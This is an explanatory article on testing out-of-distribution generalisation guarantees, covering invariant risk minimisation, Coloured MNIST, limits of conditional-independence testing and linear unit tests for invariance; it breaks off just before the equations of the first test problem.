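# Testing out-of-distribution generalisation guarantees in machine learning

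## What would it mean to guarantee that a model works in new environments?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation is a machine-learning model's ability to keep predicting correctly on data that differ statistically from its training data. Most of machine learning aims at the easier goal of in-distribution (ID) generalisation. A developer sets aside some examples at random, trains a model on the rest and then tests it on the ones set aside. Both sets come from the same probability distribution, so a good score is evidence of ID generalisation only. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (Arjovsky, 2019) gives translation as an example. For a system trained on United Nations documents, translating other UN documents is an ID problem, but translating sentences from ordinary users is an OOD problem. Those sentences may be shorter or more colloquial, or may just use some words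 more often.

No method can cope with every such change. As Arjovsky points out, generalisation is hopeless if the test data are unrelated to the training data, so every method has to assume something about how the two are related. Some methods also come with a theorem that, if the assumptions hold, the features the model relies on will keep predicting in the same way in environments that nobody has sampled yet. This is a strong guarantee, and it isn't obvious what sort of test would check it.

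### Cows on grass

The standard example comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), which tested a commercial image-recognition service on photographs of cows. The service labelled a cow on an alpine pasture "cow" with 99% confidence. For each of two photographs of cows by the sea, its top five labels included "beach" but not "cow".

Their main experiment measured the same weakness with camera traps, motion- or heat-triggered cameras that biologists leave fixed in one place. They trained a classifier on images from ten locations in the American Southwest, then tested it on images from other days at those locations and from nine new locations. The region and the animals were the same. The error rate was 19.06% at the old locations and 41.04% at the new ones. Cropping each image to the animal reduced the error rates to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the rate at the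 new locations was still more than double. The overall mix of species was similar in both groups of locations, so it probably doesn't explain the difference. Researchers still use these images to test performance in new places. *WildIng* (2026), for example, pairs them with photographs from the Serengeti to test a wildlife classifier across continents.

Each camera location is an *environment*, meaning a setting for data collection with its own probability distribution. The shape of a coyote is an *invariant feature*, because its relation to the label "coyote" stays the same at every camera. The bush behind the coyote is a *spurious feature*, or shortcut, which may predict the label very well at one camera but be useless at the next.

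Models learn shortcuts because ordinary training rewards them. Ordinary training, called *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), pools all the training data and minimises the average error. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a classifier that has to tell cows from camels. In photographs from one country, 80% of the cows stand on green pasture, and in photographs from another, 90% do. When the photographs are pooled, green is a good predictor of "cow", so ERM will use it. The difference between 80% and 90% is evidence that the link between cows and grass is unstable, but pooling removes that evidence. So does shuffling the data at random before splitting them into training and test sets, which is common practice.

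### Coloured MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues built Coloured MNIST to study a version of this problem with exact numbers. They started from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images, labelled digits 0 to 4 as 0 and digits 5 to 9 as 1, then flipped a quarter of the labels at random. A model that recognises every digit correctly is therefore right 75% of the time in any environment.

Next they colour every image red or green. The colour agrees with the (noisy) label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other, and 10% in the test environment. A classifier that uses only colour will score 85% on the two training environments together and 10% at test. One that uses only shape will score 75% in all three. Shape is the invariant feature and colour the spurious one, and a method that only minimises pooled training error can be expected to rely on colour.

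ERM does choose it. The neural network that Arjovsky and colleagues trained with ERM reached 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% at test, far below the 50% expected from random guessing. Colour is the more reliable clue in both training environments, so no rule that uses only colour and shape can beat 85% on the pooled data. The network presumably gained the other 2.4 points by memorising individual training images.

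### Worst-case risk and the idea of invariance

What one would like to minimise is the error in the worst environment that could turn up. In symbols, the worst-case risk of a predictor $f$ is

$$R^{\text{OOD}}(f) = \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}} R^e(f).$$

Here $e$ is an environment, and $R^e(f)$ is the risk of $f$ in that environment, meaning its average loss on data drawn from $e$. $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$ is the set of all environments that matter, and the training environments, $\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}$, are a few members of that set. If we count mistakes as the loss, the worst-case risk on Coloured MNIST is 25% for the shape rule and at least 90% for the colour rule.

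Nobody can compute this maximum, because most of $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$ is unseen. Replacing it with the maximum over the training environments doesn't work, because the colour rule scores 80% in the worse of its two training environments, which still beats 75%. Arjovsky and colleagues prove more generally that, under some technical conditions, minimising the worst training-environment risk leads to a solution that also fits some weighted average of the training risks, which amounts to ERM with different weights.

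A better idea from statistics is invariant causal prediction, introduced in *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015). It relies on the fact that the relation between a quantity and all its direct causes stays the same when anything else in the system changes, as long as nobody interferes with the quantity itself. For every subset of the measured variables, the method tests whether the relation between the subset and the target is the same in all environments. It keeps only the variables that appear in every subset that passes. If each test wrongly rejects a true hypothesis with probability at most $\alpha$, then with probability at least $1-\alpha$ the result contains only true causes. The method is cautious, and with data from a single environment it identifies no causes. It is a poor fit for images, because the number of subsets doubles with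 every added variable and it makes little sense to ask which pixels cause the label "cow". Arjovsky and colleagues dropped the search over variables. They instead let the model learn its own features and required those to be invariant.

### Invariant risk minimisation

The result is *invariant risk minimisation* (IRM):

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R^e(\bar{w} \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for all } e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}.$$

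The representation $\Phi$ turns the raw input into features, the classifier $w$ turns those features into a prediction, and $w \circ \Phi$ is the two applied in sequence. The sum on the left is the total training error, much as in ERM. The condition on the right, which ERM lacks, requires $w$ to be the best possible classifier on top of $\Phi$ in each training environment separately, where $\bar{w}$ ranges over all rival classifiers.

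On Coloured MNIST, this condition rules out colour and allows shape. If $\Phi$ keeps only the colour, the best estimate of how likely the label is to match the colour is 80% in one training environment and 90% in the other, so no single $w$ is best in both. If $\Phi$ keeps only the shape, the best estimate of how likely the label is to match the shape is 75% in both, so the same $w$ is best in both. A $\Phi$ that discards everything would also satisfy the condition, and the error term is there to exclude it.

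Solving the problem as written is hard, since every candidate $\Phi$ calls for a separate optimisation in every environment. So Arjovsky and colleagues propose a practical version, IRMv1:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} \Big[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \cdot \big\| \nabla_{w \mid w = 1.0}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\|^2 \Big].$$

$\Phi$ now outputs the prediction itself, and the classifier $w$ is a single number, fixed at 1.0, that multiplies this output. The term $\nabla_{w \mid w=1.0}$ is the derivative with respect to $w$ at 1.0, and it measures whether scaling the output up or down slightly would reduce the error in environment $e$. If the derivative is zero in every environment, then 1.0 is the right multiplier in all of them. The number $\lambda$, zero or larger, sets how heavily the squared derivative is penalised. With $\lambda = 0$, the objective reduces to ERM.

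A calculation on Coloured MNIST shows how the penalty works. Such classifiers usually output log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of one label divided by the probability of the other. For a colour-only model, the correct output has size $\log(0.8/0.2) \approx 1.39$ in one training environment and $\log(0.9/0.1) \approx 2.20$ in the other. Pooled training gives an output of about 1.73, which is overconfident in the first environment and underconfident in the second. The derivative is therefore nonzero in both, and the model incurs a penalty. A shape-only model should output $\log(0.75/0.25) \approx 1.10$ in both environments, so it incurs no penalty.

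Arjovsky and colleagues report these accuracies, averaged over ten runs for each trained model. The colour-only row is arithmetic from the set-up.

| Predictor | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 85% | 10% |
| Shape only (best invariant rule) | 75% | 75% |
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM (by IRMv1) | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

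IRM loses about 17 points of accuracy in training and gains about 50 at test. That is a success for a method that isn't told which feature is spurious, but its test accuracy is still six points below that of a network that never sees colour. When Arjovsky and colleagues plotted the model's outputs against the true frequencies of the labels, they found that the model was only approximately invariant, with the worst discrepancies at extreme outputs, where data are scarce. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) later reported failures of IRMv1 on variants of this task, most clearly where colour is the invariant feature and shape the spurious one.

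### The form of a guarantee

The theorems behind both methods have the same form. If the environments are related in way A and the training environments are diverse enough, the learned predictor is invariant in every environment, including those that nobody has sampled.

For invariant causal prediction, way A can be a system of linear equations with Gaussian noise in which the equation for the target is the same in every environment. The environments are diverse enough if they include a separate experiment on each of the other variables that sets it to a value different from its usual average. Peters and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, their procedure would then find all the target's direct causes.

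For IRM, way A is a different linear setup. The target $Y$ equals a fixed linear function of some hidden variables $Z_1$, plus noise that averages to zero and is independent of $Z_1$. Other hidden variables, $Z_2$, may be correlated with $Z_1$ and the noise in any way, and those correlations may change between environments. The model receives only a fixed linear mixture of $Z_1$ and $Z_2$, from which some linear operation could recover $Z_1$. In the cow example, $Z_1$ would be the animal's shape and $Z_2$ the landscape.

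Diversity means that each training environment must rule out some false solutions that the others do not. For $d$ inputs and a representation that keeps $r$ independent directions, the theorem requires more than $d - r + d/r$ training environments, so ten inputs and five directions call for more than seven. Splitting one dataset into eight random parts would not meet this requirement, because all eight parts come from the same environment. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, given the right relation and enough diversity, a representation that supports an invariant predictor across the training environments also does so across all environments. They could not prove a similar result for nonlinear models such as the network they trained on Coloured MNIST.

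These theorems establish invariance, which is weaker than accuracy. A predictor that gives the same answer for every input can be perfectly invariant. Low worst-case risk also requires the invariant features to carry enough information about the label.

### Three claims that a test might address

Suppose a team trains a model with IRM on X-rays from four hospitals and finds that it does well at a fifth. This result may support only part of "the guarantee", which combines several claims that need different evidence.

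One claim is that the theorem is true, which depends only on its proof. The theorem would still be true if the model had done badly at the fifth hospital, since its assumptions might not hold for X-rays.

Another claim is that the assumptions hold for these data. This is a claim about hospitals, including those from which the team has no images. Data can provide evidence against it. For example, invariant causal prediction tests subsets of variables for invariance across the training environments, and if it rejects every subset, at least one assumption is wrong for those data. A failure to reject is much weaker evidence that the assumptions hold, because the test covers only the environments in the sample.

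The last claim is that a particular trained model, meaning one set of learned weights, is invariant. This can be false even when the theorem is true and its assumptions hold, because training may have gone wrong. Training with the IRMv1 objective is sensitive to initialisation, and the penalty has to be estimated from limited data. The claim can also be true when no theorem supports it. The greyscale network on Coloured MNIST was trained with plain ERM, but it is invariant to colour because its inputs contained none.

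Coloured MNIST tests almost only the last of these claims. Its designers chose how the environments are related, so there is nothing to discover about that relation, and the linear theorem does not apply to the network.

### What a software unit test presupposes

Programmers routinely use unit tests to check small guarantees about their code. A unit test runs one small piece of a program in isolation on a chosen input and compares the output with an answer written beforehand. For example, a test might give an addition function 2 and 3 and check that it returns 5. Unit tests run quickly, so programmers rerun them after every change, and a failure shows roughly where the fault lies. A pass rules out one particular error, but it cannot show that the function adds correctly for every pair of numbers.

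All this assumes that somebody knows the right answer. Software engineers call a procedure that separates correct from incorrect behaviour a *test oracle*. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues survey how hard it is to obtain a good one. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything correct. Both definitions refer to a ground truth that, as Barr and colleagues concede, nobody can know except in the most trivial cases. We can know the right answer for addition, but not which features of a photograph a cow detector should rely on at a beach that no one has photographed yet.

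One way out is to build the data so that the invariant feature is known in advance. Coloured MNIST does this with images, and *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (Aubin, Słowik and colleagues, 2021) does it with six much smaller problems, named after programmers' unit tests. Machine-learning researchers also use the word "oracle" for something else, a baseline model for which the spurious features are already useless, like the greyscale network. An oracle baseline gives the score to expect from a model that ignores the shortcut, but it doesn't establish how close another model must come. The adding function passes its test if it returns 5, but somebody has to decide whether IRM passes with 66.9% on a task where ERM scored 17.1% and the oracle baseline 73.0%.

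## Why is such a guarantee hard to verify with a unit test?

Suppose the team with the X-ray model has agreed on a pass mark, and the model reaches it at the fifth hospital. The team has checked one hospital, but the guarantee covers every hospital in $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$, including ones that don't exist yet. A programmer testing an addition function could quickly run a million more checks, whereas the team has to negotiate access to every new hospital. Some of the obstacles below would remain even with unlimited data from each hospital.

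### A few environments out of many

Treat hospitals as random draws from some population, and let $p$ be the share of hospitals at which the model would fail. The probability that $n$ randomly drawn hospitals all pass is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that still gives such a run of passes a 5% chance is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

| Environments tested, all passing | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
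|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

A model that passes at all five test hospitals might still fail at almost half of all hospitals. Collecting more X-rays from the same five hospitals makes each hospital's pass-or-fail result more reliable, but $n$, the number of hospitals tested, is still five.

The number of environments also limits what can be guaranteed from training. *Finding lost DG* (Li, Gouk and Hospedales, 2022) treats environments as random draws too, and bounds a trained model's average error over the whole population of environments. One term in the bound is $3\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/2n}$, where $n$ is the number of training environments and the bound holds with probability at least $1-2\delta$. With five environments and 95% confidence, this term is about 2, which makes the bound useless because the error cannot exceed 1. Reducing the term to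 0.1 takes almost 2,000 environments. The bound is loose because it has to hold for every model the training method could have produced, but adding more images per environment does not shrink this term.

Both calculations concern the whole population of environments, whereas the guarantee concerns the worst one. A model that fails at 1% of hospitals breaks the guarantee if those hospitals are in $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$. Li and colleagues get closer to the worst case by showing that, with probability at least $1-\kappa$, the error in a newly drawn environment is at most the average error plus $\sqrt{(1-\kappa)/\kappa}$ standard deviations, where the standard deviation measures how much the error varies between environments. Covering 95% of environments requires 4.4 standard deviations, and covering 99% requires almost 10. The multiplier grows without limit as $\kappa$ approaches zero, so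 the bound can't cover every environment unless the standard deviation is zero. That would mean the model has the same error everywhere, which is close to what the test was meant to find out. As Li and colleagues point out, a small spread across the available environments doesn't establish a small spread across the population.

All this assumes that the hospitals were sampled at random. Hospitals that share data with researchers are probably larger and better equipped than the rest, and if so, even the 45% is unjustified.

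### Testing invariance directly

Instead of counting failures, one could test for invariance itself. If the features are invariant, then among X-rays with the same feature values, the share of patients with pneumonia is the same at every hospital. In statistical terms, the label $Y$ is *conditionally independent* of the environment $E$ given the features:

$$Y \perp E \mid \Phi(X).$$

This is slightly stronger than the IRM condition, which concerns only the average label at each feature value. The two conditions are equivalent when the label is binary. Invariant causal prediction already runs such tests on subsets of measured variables.

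A statistical test of invariance raises an alarm when the data look incompatible with invariance. The test is *valid* at level $\alpha$, say 5%, if it raises a false alarm with probability at most $\alpha$ whenever invariance holds. Its *power* is the probability of an alarm when invariance fails. *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018) proves that if the features are continuous, any test that is valid for every invariant distribution has power at most $\alpha$ against every alternative. Such a test does no better than a rule that ignores the data and raises an alarm at random 5% of the time, however large the sample and however strong the violation of invariance.

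Such a guarantee is hard to verify because features can contain information that a test can't detect in a realistic dataset. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. Draw a random number $C$, and let $A$ and $B$ each equal the thirtieth decimal digit of $C$ plus some independent noise. In any realistic dataset, $A$ and $B$ look strongly related and $C$ looks irrelevant. But the exact value of $C$ includes the digit, and given the digit, $A$ and $B$ are independent. Shah and Peters use the same idea in a general proof. They start from any distribution with a real dependence and encode one variable in the remote digits of the conditioning variable. Conditional independence now holds exactly, but the samples have barely changed, so a test that detected dependence before will report it again, this time falsely. For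 the X-ray model, the remote digits of a feature might encode the hospital.

Real data are unlikely to encode hospitals in the thirtieth decimal place, and He and colleagues don't think such constructions explain why these tests fail in practice. They attribute the failures of a popular family of tests to errors in estimating how each variable varies with the features. These errors look like leftover dependence and lead to false alarms. A setting of the test that improves its power also tends to produce more false alarms. An alarm from such a test is therefore not conclusive evidence against invariance either.

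Extra assumptions restore power, and there are several to choose from:

- If the features take only a few values, one can run an ordinary independence test within each value. For a colour-only model on Coloured MNIST, this means comparing the labels of red images across environments, then doing the same for green.
- If the relations are smooth enough to learn, Shah and Peters propose predicting each of the two variables from the features and checking whether the prediction errors are correlated. Here the two variables would be the label and the environment. The main requirement is that the product of the two mean squared errors shrinks faster than one over the number of examples. The test will miss dependences that cancel out, such as a disease being more common at hospital A for low feature values and at hospital B for high ones.
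- If one knows exactly how the environment depends on the features, a valid test with power exists. Statisticians call this the Model-X setting. The designer of a synthetic dataset may be in it, but a hospital team would have to estimate the relation. He and Sutherland (2026), in *Sequential Kernel-based Conditional Independence Testing via Adaptive Betting*, report a test for data that arrive in sequence that tolerates estimation errors much better than earlier ones.

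None of these assumptions follows from the data alone. Shah and Peters conclude that choosing a test requires knowledge of the subject matter.

### Too few environments to single out the invariant feature

Even perfect knowledge of the training environments may not be enough. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, study a model in which the learner has infinite data from each of $E$ training environments. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and nature then draws two groups of hidden features:

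$$z_c \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_c,\ \sigma_c^2 I), \qquad z_e \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_e,\ \sigma_e^2 I).$$

The features in $z_c$ are invariant because their mean $\mu_c$ and variance $\sigma_c^2$ are the same in every environment, while the $d_e$ features in $z_e$ are spurious because their mean $\mu_e$ and variance $\sigma_e^2$ change with the environment. The learner observes only the mixture $x = f(z_c, z_e)$, from which some function could recover both groups of features.

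When $f$ is linear and $E > d_e$, every linear representation that satisfies the IRM condition and has a non-trivial classifier on top ignores the spurious features, outside some degenerate cases. If $f$ is linear but $E \le d_e$, and the environments' mean vectors are linearly independent, there is a representation that uses spurious features, satisfies the IRM condition and has lower error than the best invariant predictor, so it scores better on the IRM objective.

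For example, two spurious features, greenness and brightness, might each have variance 1. Their means are 1 and 2 (times the label) in one training environment, and 2 and 1 in the other. Each feature alone is unstable, but their sum has mean 3 and variance 2 in both environments, so the best classifier on top of it is the same in both and the IRM condition holds. If the only invariant feature has mean 1 and variance 1, a classifier that uses it is wrong 15.9% of the time, while one that uses the sum is wrong 1.7% of the time. In a new environment where the means are $-1$ and $-2$, the classifier that uses the sum is wrong 98.3% of the time.

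A third training environment with means 1 and 1 would have exposed the problem, because the sum has mean 2 there. In general, each environment adds one equation that a misleading combination of spurious features must satisfy, and when there are more equations than spurious features, only the zero combination satisfies them all. For ten inputs, five of them spurious, six environments are enough, although the theorem of Arjovsky and colleagues requires eight. But nobody knows how many spurious features an X-ray has, and there could easily be thousands.

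For non-linear $f$, counting equations no longer helps. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that, close to the training environments, uses only the invariant features. Everywhere else, it uses all the features, as ERM would. With 100 spurious features of variance 1, one version of this predictor differs from the ideal one on at most about four training examples in a million. The IRMv1 penalty shrinks with the square of that fraction, so it is close to zero. In any environment far enough from the training ones, though, the predictor matches ERM on almost every input. If the spurious correlations there are reversed strongly enough, its error rate is above roughly 97%.

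This proves that a bad solution exists, but not that training would find it. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) also notes that the construction needs training environments that barely overlap. The result is still a problem for test design, because a held-out sample from the training environments would need about 270,000 examples before one could expect a single discrepancy.

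### An objective that misses the invariance

More environments would solve the linear problem, but not a simpler one from *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, which reduces Coloured MNIST to two bits. The label $Y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. The shape bit $X_1$ matches the label 90% of the time in every environment. The colour bit $X_2$ matches it 80% of the time in one training environment, 75% in the other and 10% at test. The loss is half the squared difference between the model's output and the label.

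The IRMv1 penalty is zero if, in every training environment, the average of $(\varphi - Y)\,\varphi$ is zero, where $\varphi$ is the model's output. Let $a$ be the output when both bits are $+1$, and $b$ the output when shape is $+1$ and colour is $-1$. By symmetry, consider only models whose outputs for the two opposite inputs are $-a$ and $-b$. If the colour bit is wrong with probability $\beta$, the condition becomes

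$$a^2(0.9 - 0.8\beta) + b^2(0.1 + 0.8\beta) = a(0.9-\beta) + b(\beta - 0.1).$$

Both sides are linear in $\beta$, so a pair $(a,b)$ that satisfies the equation for two values of $\beta$ satisfies it for all of them, and adding more environments eliminates no solutions. The equation has exactly four solutions. One always outputs zero, and another, $a = b = 0.8$, uses only shape. The remaining two, $(0.956,\ 0.294)$ and $(0.294,\ 0.956)$, also use colour. The method picks $(0.956,\ 0.294)$ because it has the lowest training loss of the four.

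| Predictor | $a$ | $b$ | Loss, colour 80% right | Loss, colour 75% right | Loss at test, colour 10% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.938 | 0.446 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Shape only (IRM as first defined) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM with a single multiplier | 0.956 | 0.294 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always zero | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The practical version of IRM depends on colour more than ERM does and performs worse at test time. Raising the penalty weight $\lambda$ makes this worse because it moves the solution away from ERM and towards the bad predictor.

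The penalty misses the problem because two errors cancel. When both bits are $+1$, the average label is 0.946 in one training environment and 0.929 in the other, so an output of 0.956 is too high in both. When shape is $+1$ and colour is $-1$, the averages are 0.385 and 0.5, so an output of 0.294 is too low in both. IRMv1 checks only whether multiplying all outputs by one number would reduce the loss, and here it wouldn't. The original IRM condition rules this predictor out because it allows the classifier to be any function, including one that corrects the two outputs separately.

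A test that measured only accuracy would also miss the failure. ERM, the shape-only rule and the single-multiplier version of IRM all give outputs with the same sign as the shape bit, so all three are right 90% of the time in every environment, including the test environment. They differ only in the confidence of their predictions.

One possible repair is to also require equal losses across environments. That would exclude the bad predictor, whose training losses are 0.15 and 0.17, and keep the shape-only rule. *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022) analyses the two-bit example with such a constraint. But equal losses are the wrong requirement if some environments are noisier than others, as hospitals with old scanners may be.

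It was also lucky that two environments settled the matter for all values of $\beta$. The same paper proves that, when inputs and labels take finitely many values, almost any two environments identify everything that is invariant in the original sense, provided that the probabilities vary analytically with the environment's parameters. The values of an analytic function on a small interval determine it everywhere. If the probabilities vary only continuously, even infinitely many training environments may be too few, because the pattern can change just outside the range they cover. Data from inside that range cannot show whether the probabilities vary analytically or only continuously.

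### No expected output to compare with

In the two-bit example, shape was the right answer because the example's designers chose it. A photograph or an X-ray may not have a single right answer.

Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) return to the example of cows and camels in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*. Suppose the background matches the animal (grass for cows, sand for camels) 95% of the time in one training environment and 70% in another. An invariant predictor will ignore the background because its reliability varies. This is the best choice when the background is always misleading, but in any environment where the background matches more than half the time, the predictor may lose accuracy without any benefit. Whether a cow detector should use grass therefore depends on where people will use it, and a tester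 has to decide that before writing an expected output.

There can also be several invariant features. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* constructs a family of environments with two, and no invariant predictor can use both. A predictor based on the first has a loss of 0.47 in every environment, while one based on the second has a loss of $0.47 + 0.09\,\theta$, where $\theta$ varies between environments from $-1/6$ to $1/3$. If $\theta$ is negative in every training environment, IRM will choose the second feature, even though the resulting predictor is barely better than always answering zero when $\theta = 1/3$. Because this feature is invariant, IRM would pass a test that checked only for invariance, but it would fail a test of worst-case loss.

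In medical data, it can also be unclear whether a feature should count as invariant. Suppose every hospital in the study X-rays its sickest patients in bed, with a portable machine that leaves a recognisable mark on the image. The mark would predict severe disease equally well at every hospital, so it would meet the statistical definition of an invariant feature. A radiologist would still call it a shortcut, because a hospital could change its procedure. Which view is right depends on which environments belong in $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$, and existing images cannot settle that, however many there are.

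Testers usually measure accuracy in a held-out environment instead, because they do have correct labels for it. This tests the model's outputs but not which features it uses, and models with the same score may use different features (underspecification). Oracle baselines, which are trained on data with the spurious feature removed, don't help much either, because testers have to know what to remove. Colour is easy to remove from an image of a digit, but to remove "the background" from an X-ray, testers must know which parts are background.

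### Finding the cause of a failure

If the addition function returns 6 for 2 and 3, the bug is in the function, but a model trained with IRM can do badly in a new environment for several reasons. The assumptions about the environments could be wrong, the training objective could be flawed, the optimiser could fail to minimise it, or hyperparameters such as $\lambda$ could be poorly tuned. A small sample alone can also cause a bad result.

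Tuning makes even the original result on Coloured MNIST hard to interpret. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* reports that Arjovsky and colleagues chose the hyperparameters for IRMv1 partly by looking at accuracy in the test environment but chose those for ERM arbitrarily, which gave IRMv1 a significant advantage. When the 2021 paper ran both methods 100 times with random hyperparameters, IRMv1 still had a much lower test loss than ERM on the original task, so tuning did not explain all of its advantage. But the run that best minimised the IRMv1 objective on the training environments did notably worse at test than a model that always outputs zero. Someone without access to the test environment would therefore have had no good way to pick a successful run.

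The paper then trained networks on an image version of the two-bit problem, where the theory predicts that IRMv1 will do worse than ERM, but the two methods did about equally well. The networks probably didn't reach the minimum of the objective, in which case imperfect training partly hid a flaw in the objective. To study the objective separately from training, the paper had to list the candidate solutions of the two-bit problem explicitly, because common optimisers sometimes got stuck.

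Sampling noise alone can cause a failure. Suppose there are three two-bit environments in which shape predicts the label wrongly 25% of the time and colour does so 10%, 20% and 30% of the time, respectively. With exact probabilities, IRM finds the shape rule, even in its single-multiplier form. But if each probability shifts by half a percentage point or less, as it would in a finite sample, no useful predictor satisfies IRM's condition exactly, and the single-multiplier version always outputs zero. The softer penalty in IRMv1 can tolerate some noise, but only with a suitable $\lambda$, and in 2021 there was no principled way to choose one.

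### Limits on computation

Another possible cause is that the invariant feature exists but no fast algorithm can find it. For linear regression, Gu and colleagues study the problem of deciding, from exact covariances in two environments, whether any non-empty set of variables has the same non-zero regression coefficients in both. They prove that this is NP-hard, even when the data determine the invariant solution. An algorithm that solved every instance quickly would therefore also give a fast way to solve many problems that most computer scientists consider intractable. NP-hardness describes the worst case, however, and Gu and colleagues also give a method that works efficiently under extra conditions.

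Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, ask whether fast algorithms can fail on data that one could actually generate, with enough examples for a slow algorithm to succeed. They prove that the answer is yes, if a certain assumption holds. The assumption is that one can generate labelled data with a hidden direction, involving only a few of the inputs, that predicts the label. A search through all candidates must be able to find this direction from a moderate number of examples, while no polynomial-time algorithm can. (An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.)

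Zhou and colleagues turn such data into an invariance problem by adding one spurious input, which equals the label times a number that differs between environments, plus noise. Two environments are enough. The hidden direction is then the unique best solution under a score that rewards prediction and penalises instability. Exhaustive search finds this solution, but any polynomial-time algorithm that came within a fixed distance of it would contradict the assumption.

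The theorem depends mostly on its assumption, which is motivated by the planted-clique problem of finding a hidden, fully connected group in a random network. Many researchers assume that problem is hard, but Zhou and colleagues say explicitly that they have not derived their assumption from it. Their spurious input is also easy to detect, since its covariance with the label changes between environments. The hard part is finding the predictive direction among the other inputs. The theorem therefore shows that learning invariant features can be hard because finding sparse predictive features is hard, which is a slightly weaker claim than the paper's title suggests.

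Their analysis of sample size is more directly useful to a tester. It covers a linear model with Gaussian noise, in which environments differ only in how strongly the spurious inputs follow the label. If they don't differ at all, no amount of data identifies the invariant features. If they do differ, and in enough directions, the number of examples needed per environment is proportional to

$$\frac{k(d-k)}{|\mathcal{E}|\,\gamma^2},$$

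where $k$ of the $d$ dimensions are invariant, $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of environments and $\gamma$ measures how much the environments differ. Halving $\gamma$ quadruples the requirement.

Experiments on synthetic data with 20 inputs, usually four of them invariant, are consistent with this. When $\gamma$ rose from 0.1 to 0.6, the share of invariant inputs that the method correctly selected rose from 20%, the rate expected from random guessing, to 100%. On the hardest instances, the best fast method needed up to 27 times as many examples as exhaustive search. There are only 4,845 ways to choose four inputs out of 20, so a tester can run exhaustive search as a reference on a problem this small. If it succeeds where a fast method fails on the same data, the data contained enough information and the failure is due to the fast method.

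Zhou and colleagues also varied the number of training examples in a version of Coloured MNIST. With 500 examples, IRM reached 72.0% accuracy in the new environment, compared with 82.0% for a greyscale oracle baseline. With 2,000, it reached 91.0%, compared with 93.0%. A tester who stopped at 500 might have blamed the objective for a gap that mostly disappeared with more data. They warn against treating the gap as evidence of computational hardness in neural networks, since the greyscale model receives a different input. They advise measuring how much the environments differ before blaming the algorithm.

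### Refutation and conditional support

A failed test can disprove the guarantee with far fewer assumptions than a passed test needs to support it. If the X-ray model does badly at a sixth hospital, on a sample large enough to rule out bad luck, then it does not work at every hospital. It doesn't matter how the team chose the hospital or whether anyone knows which features the model uses.

The team can therefore deliberately pick a difficult hospital, such as the one with the oldest scanner. This is more likely to expose a fault than picking one at random, but the formula for the failure rate no longer applies, since it requires random draws. A team that wants to both seriously try to refute the guarantee and estimate the failure rate needs two separate sets of hospitals.

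Passing a test can support a conditional claim. If a model passes at 300 hospitals, this supports the claim that it fails at no more than about 1% of hospitals, provided the 300 were a random sample of the places where people will use it. A conditional-independence test that detects no dependence supports invariance if the relations are smooth and the sample is large enough to reveal the dependence of concern. Certificates, which are proved bounds on a model's error in new environments, also hold only under certain conditions.

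The value of such a claim depends on its conditions. Arjovsky describes the field as a search for assumptions that are weak enough to be roughly true of real problems and strong enough to improve generalisation. The designer of a synthetic problem can make the assumptions true and supply as many environments as the theorem requires. If the method still fails, the cause must be the objective, the optimiser, the tuning or the sample size. A pass is evidence that the method works when its assumptions hold, but it doesn't show whether they hold for X-rays.

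## What do the linear unit tests for invariance check, and which methods pass?

In 2021 Aubin and colleagues published six test problems of this kind, made up of three small linear problems, each with a plain version and a rotated one. A linear model for these problems has about ten weights, so if a method for finding invariant features fails, the complexity of a neural network can't be the reason. In the original experiments, none of the three methods designed to find such features passed all six tests. Later experiments reversed some of those results, largely by training for longer.

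### How the tests work

By default, each problem has ten inputs, five invariant ($x_{\text{inv}}$) and five spurious ($x_{\text{spu}}$). There are three training environments with 10,000 examples each. The validation and test data follow the same equations as the training data, but Aubin and colleagues randomly shuffle the spurious inputs among the test examples. Each test example keeps its own label and invariant inputs but receives the spurious inputs of another example. The shuffling therefore worsens the predictions only of models that rely on the spurious inputs.

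For the oracle baseline, they train an ERM model on data in which the spurious inputs are already shuffled.

### Example 1: regression from causes and effects

The task in Example 1 is to predict a number from its causes and its effects. Arjovsky and colleagues had used a version of it to introduce IRM. In environment $e$, with noise level $\sigma_e$, the equations are

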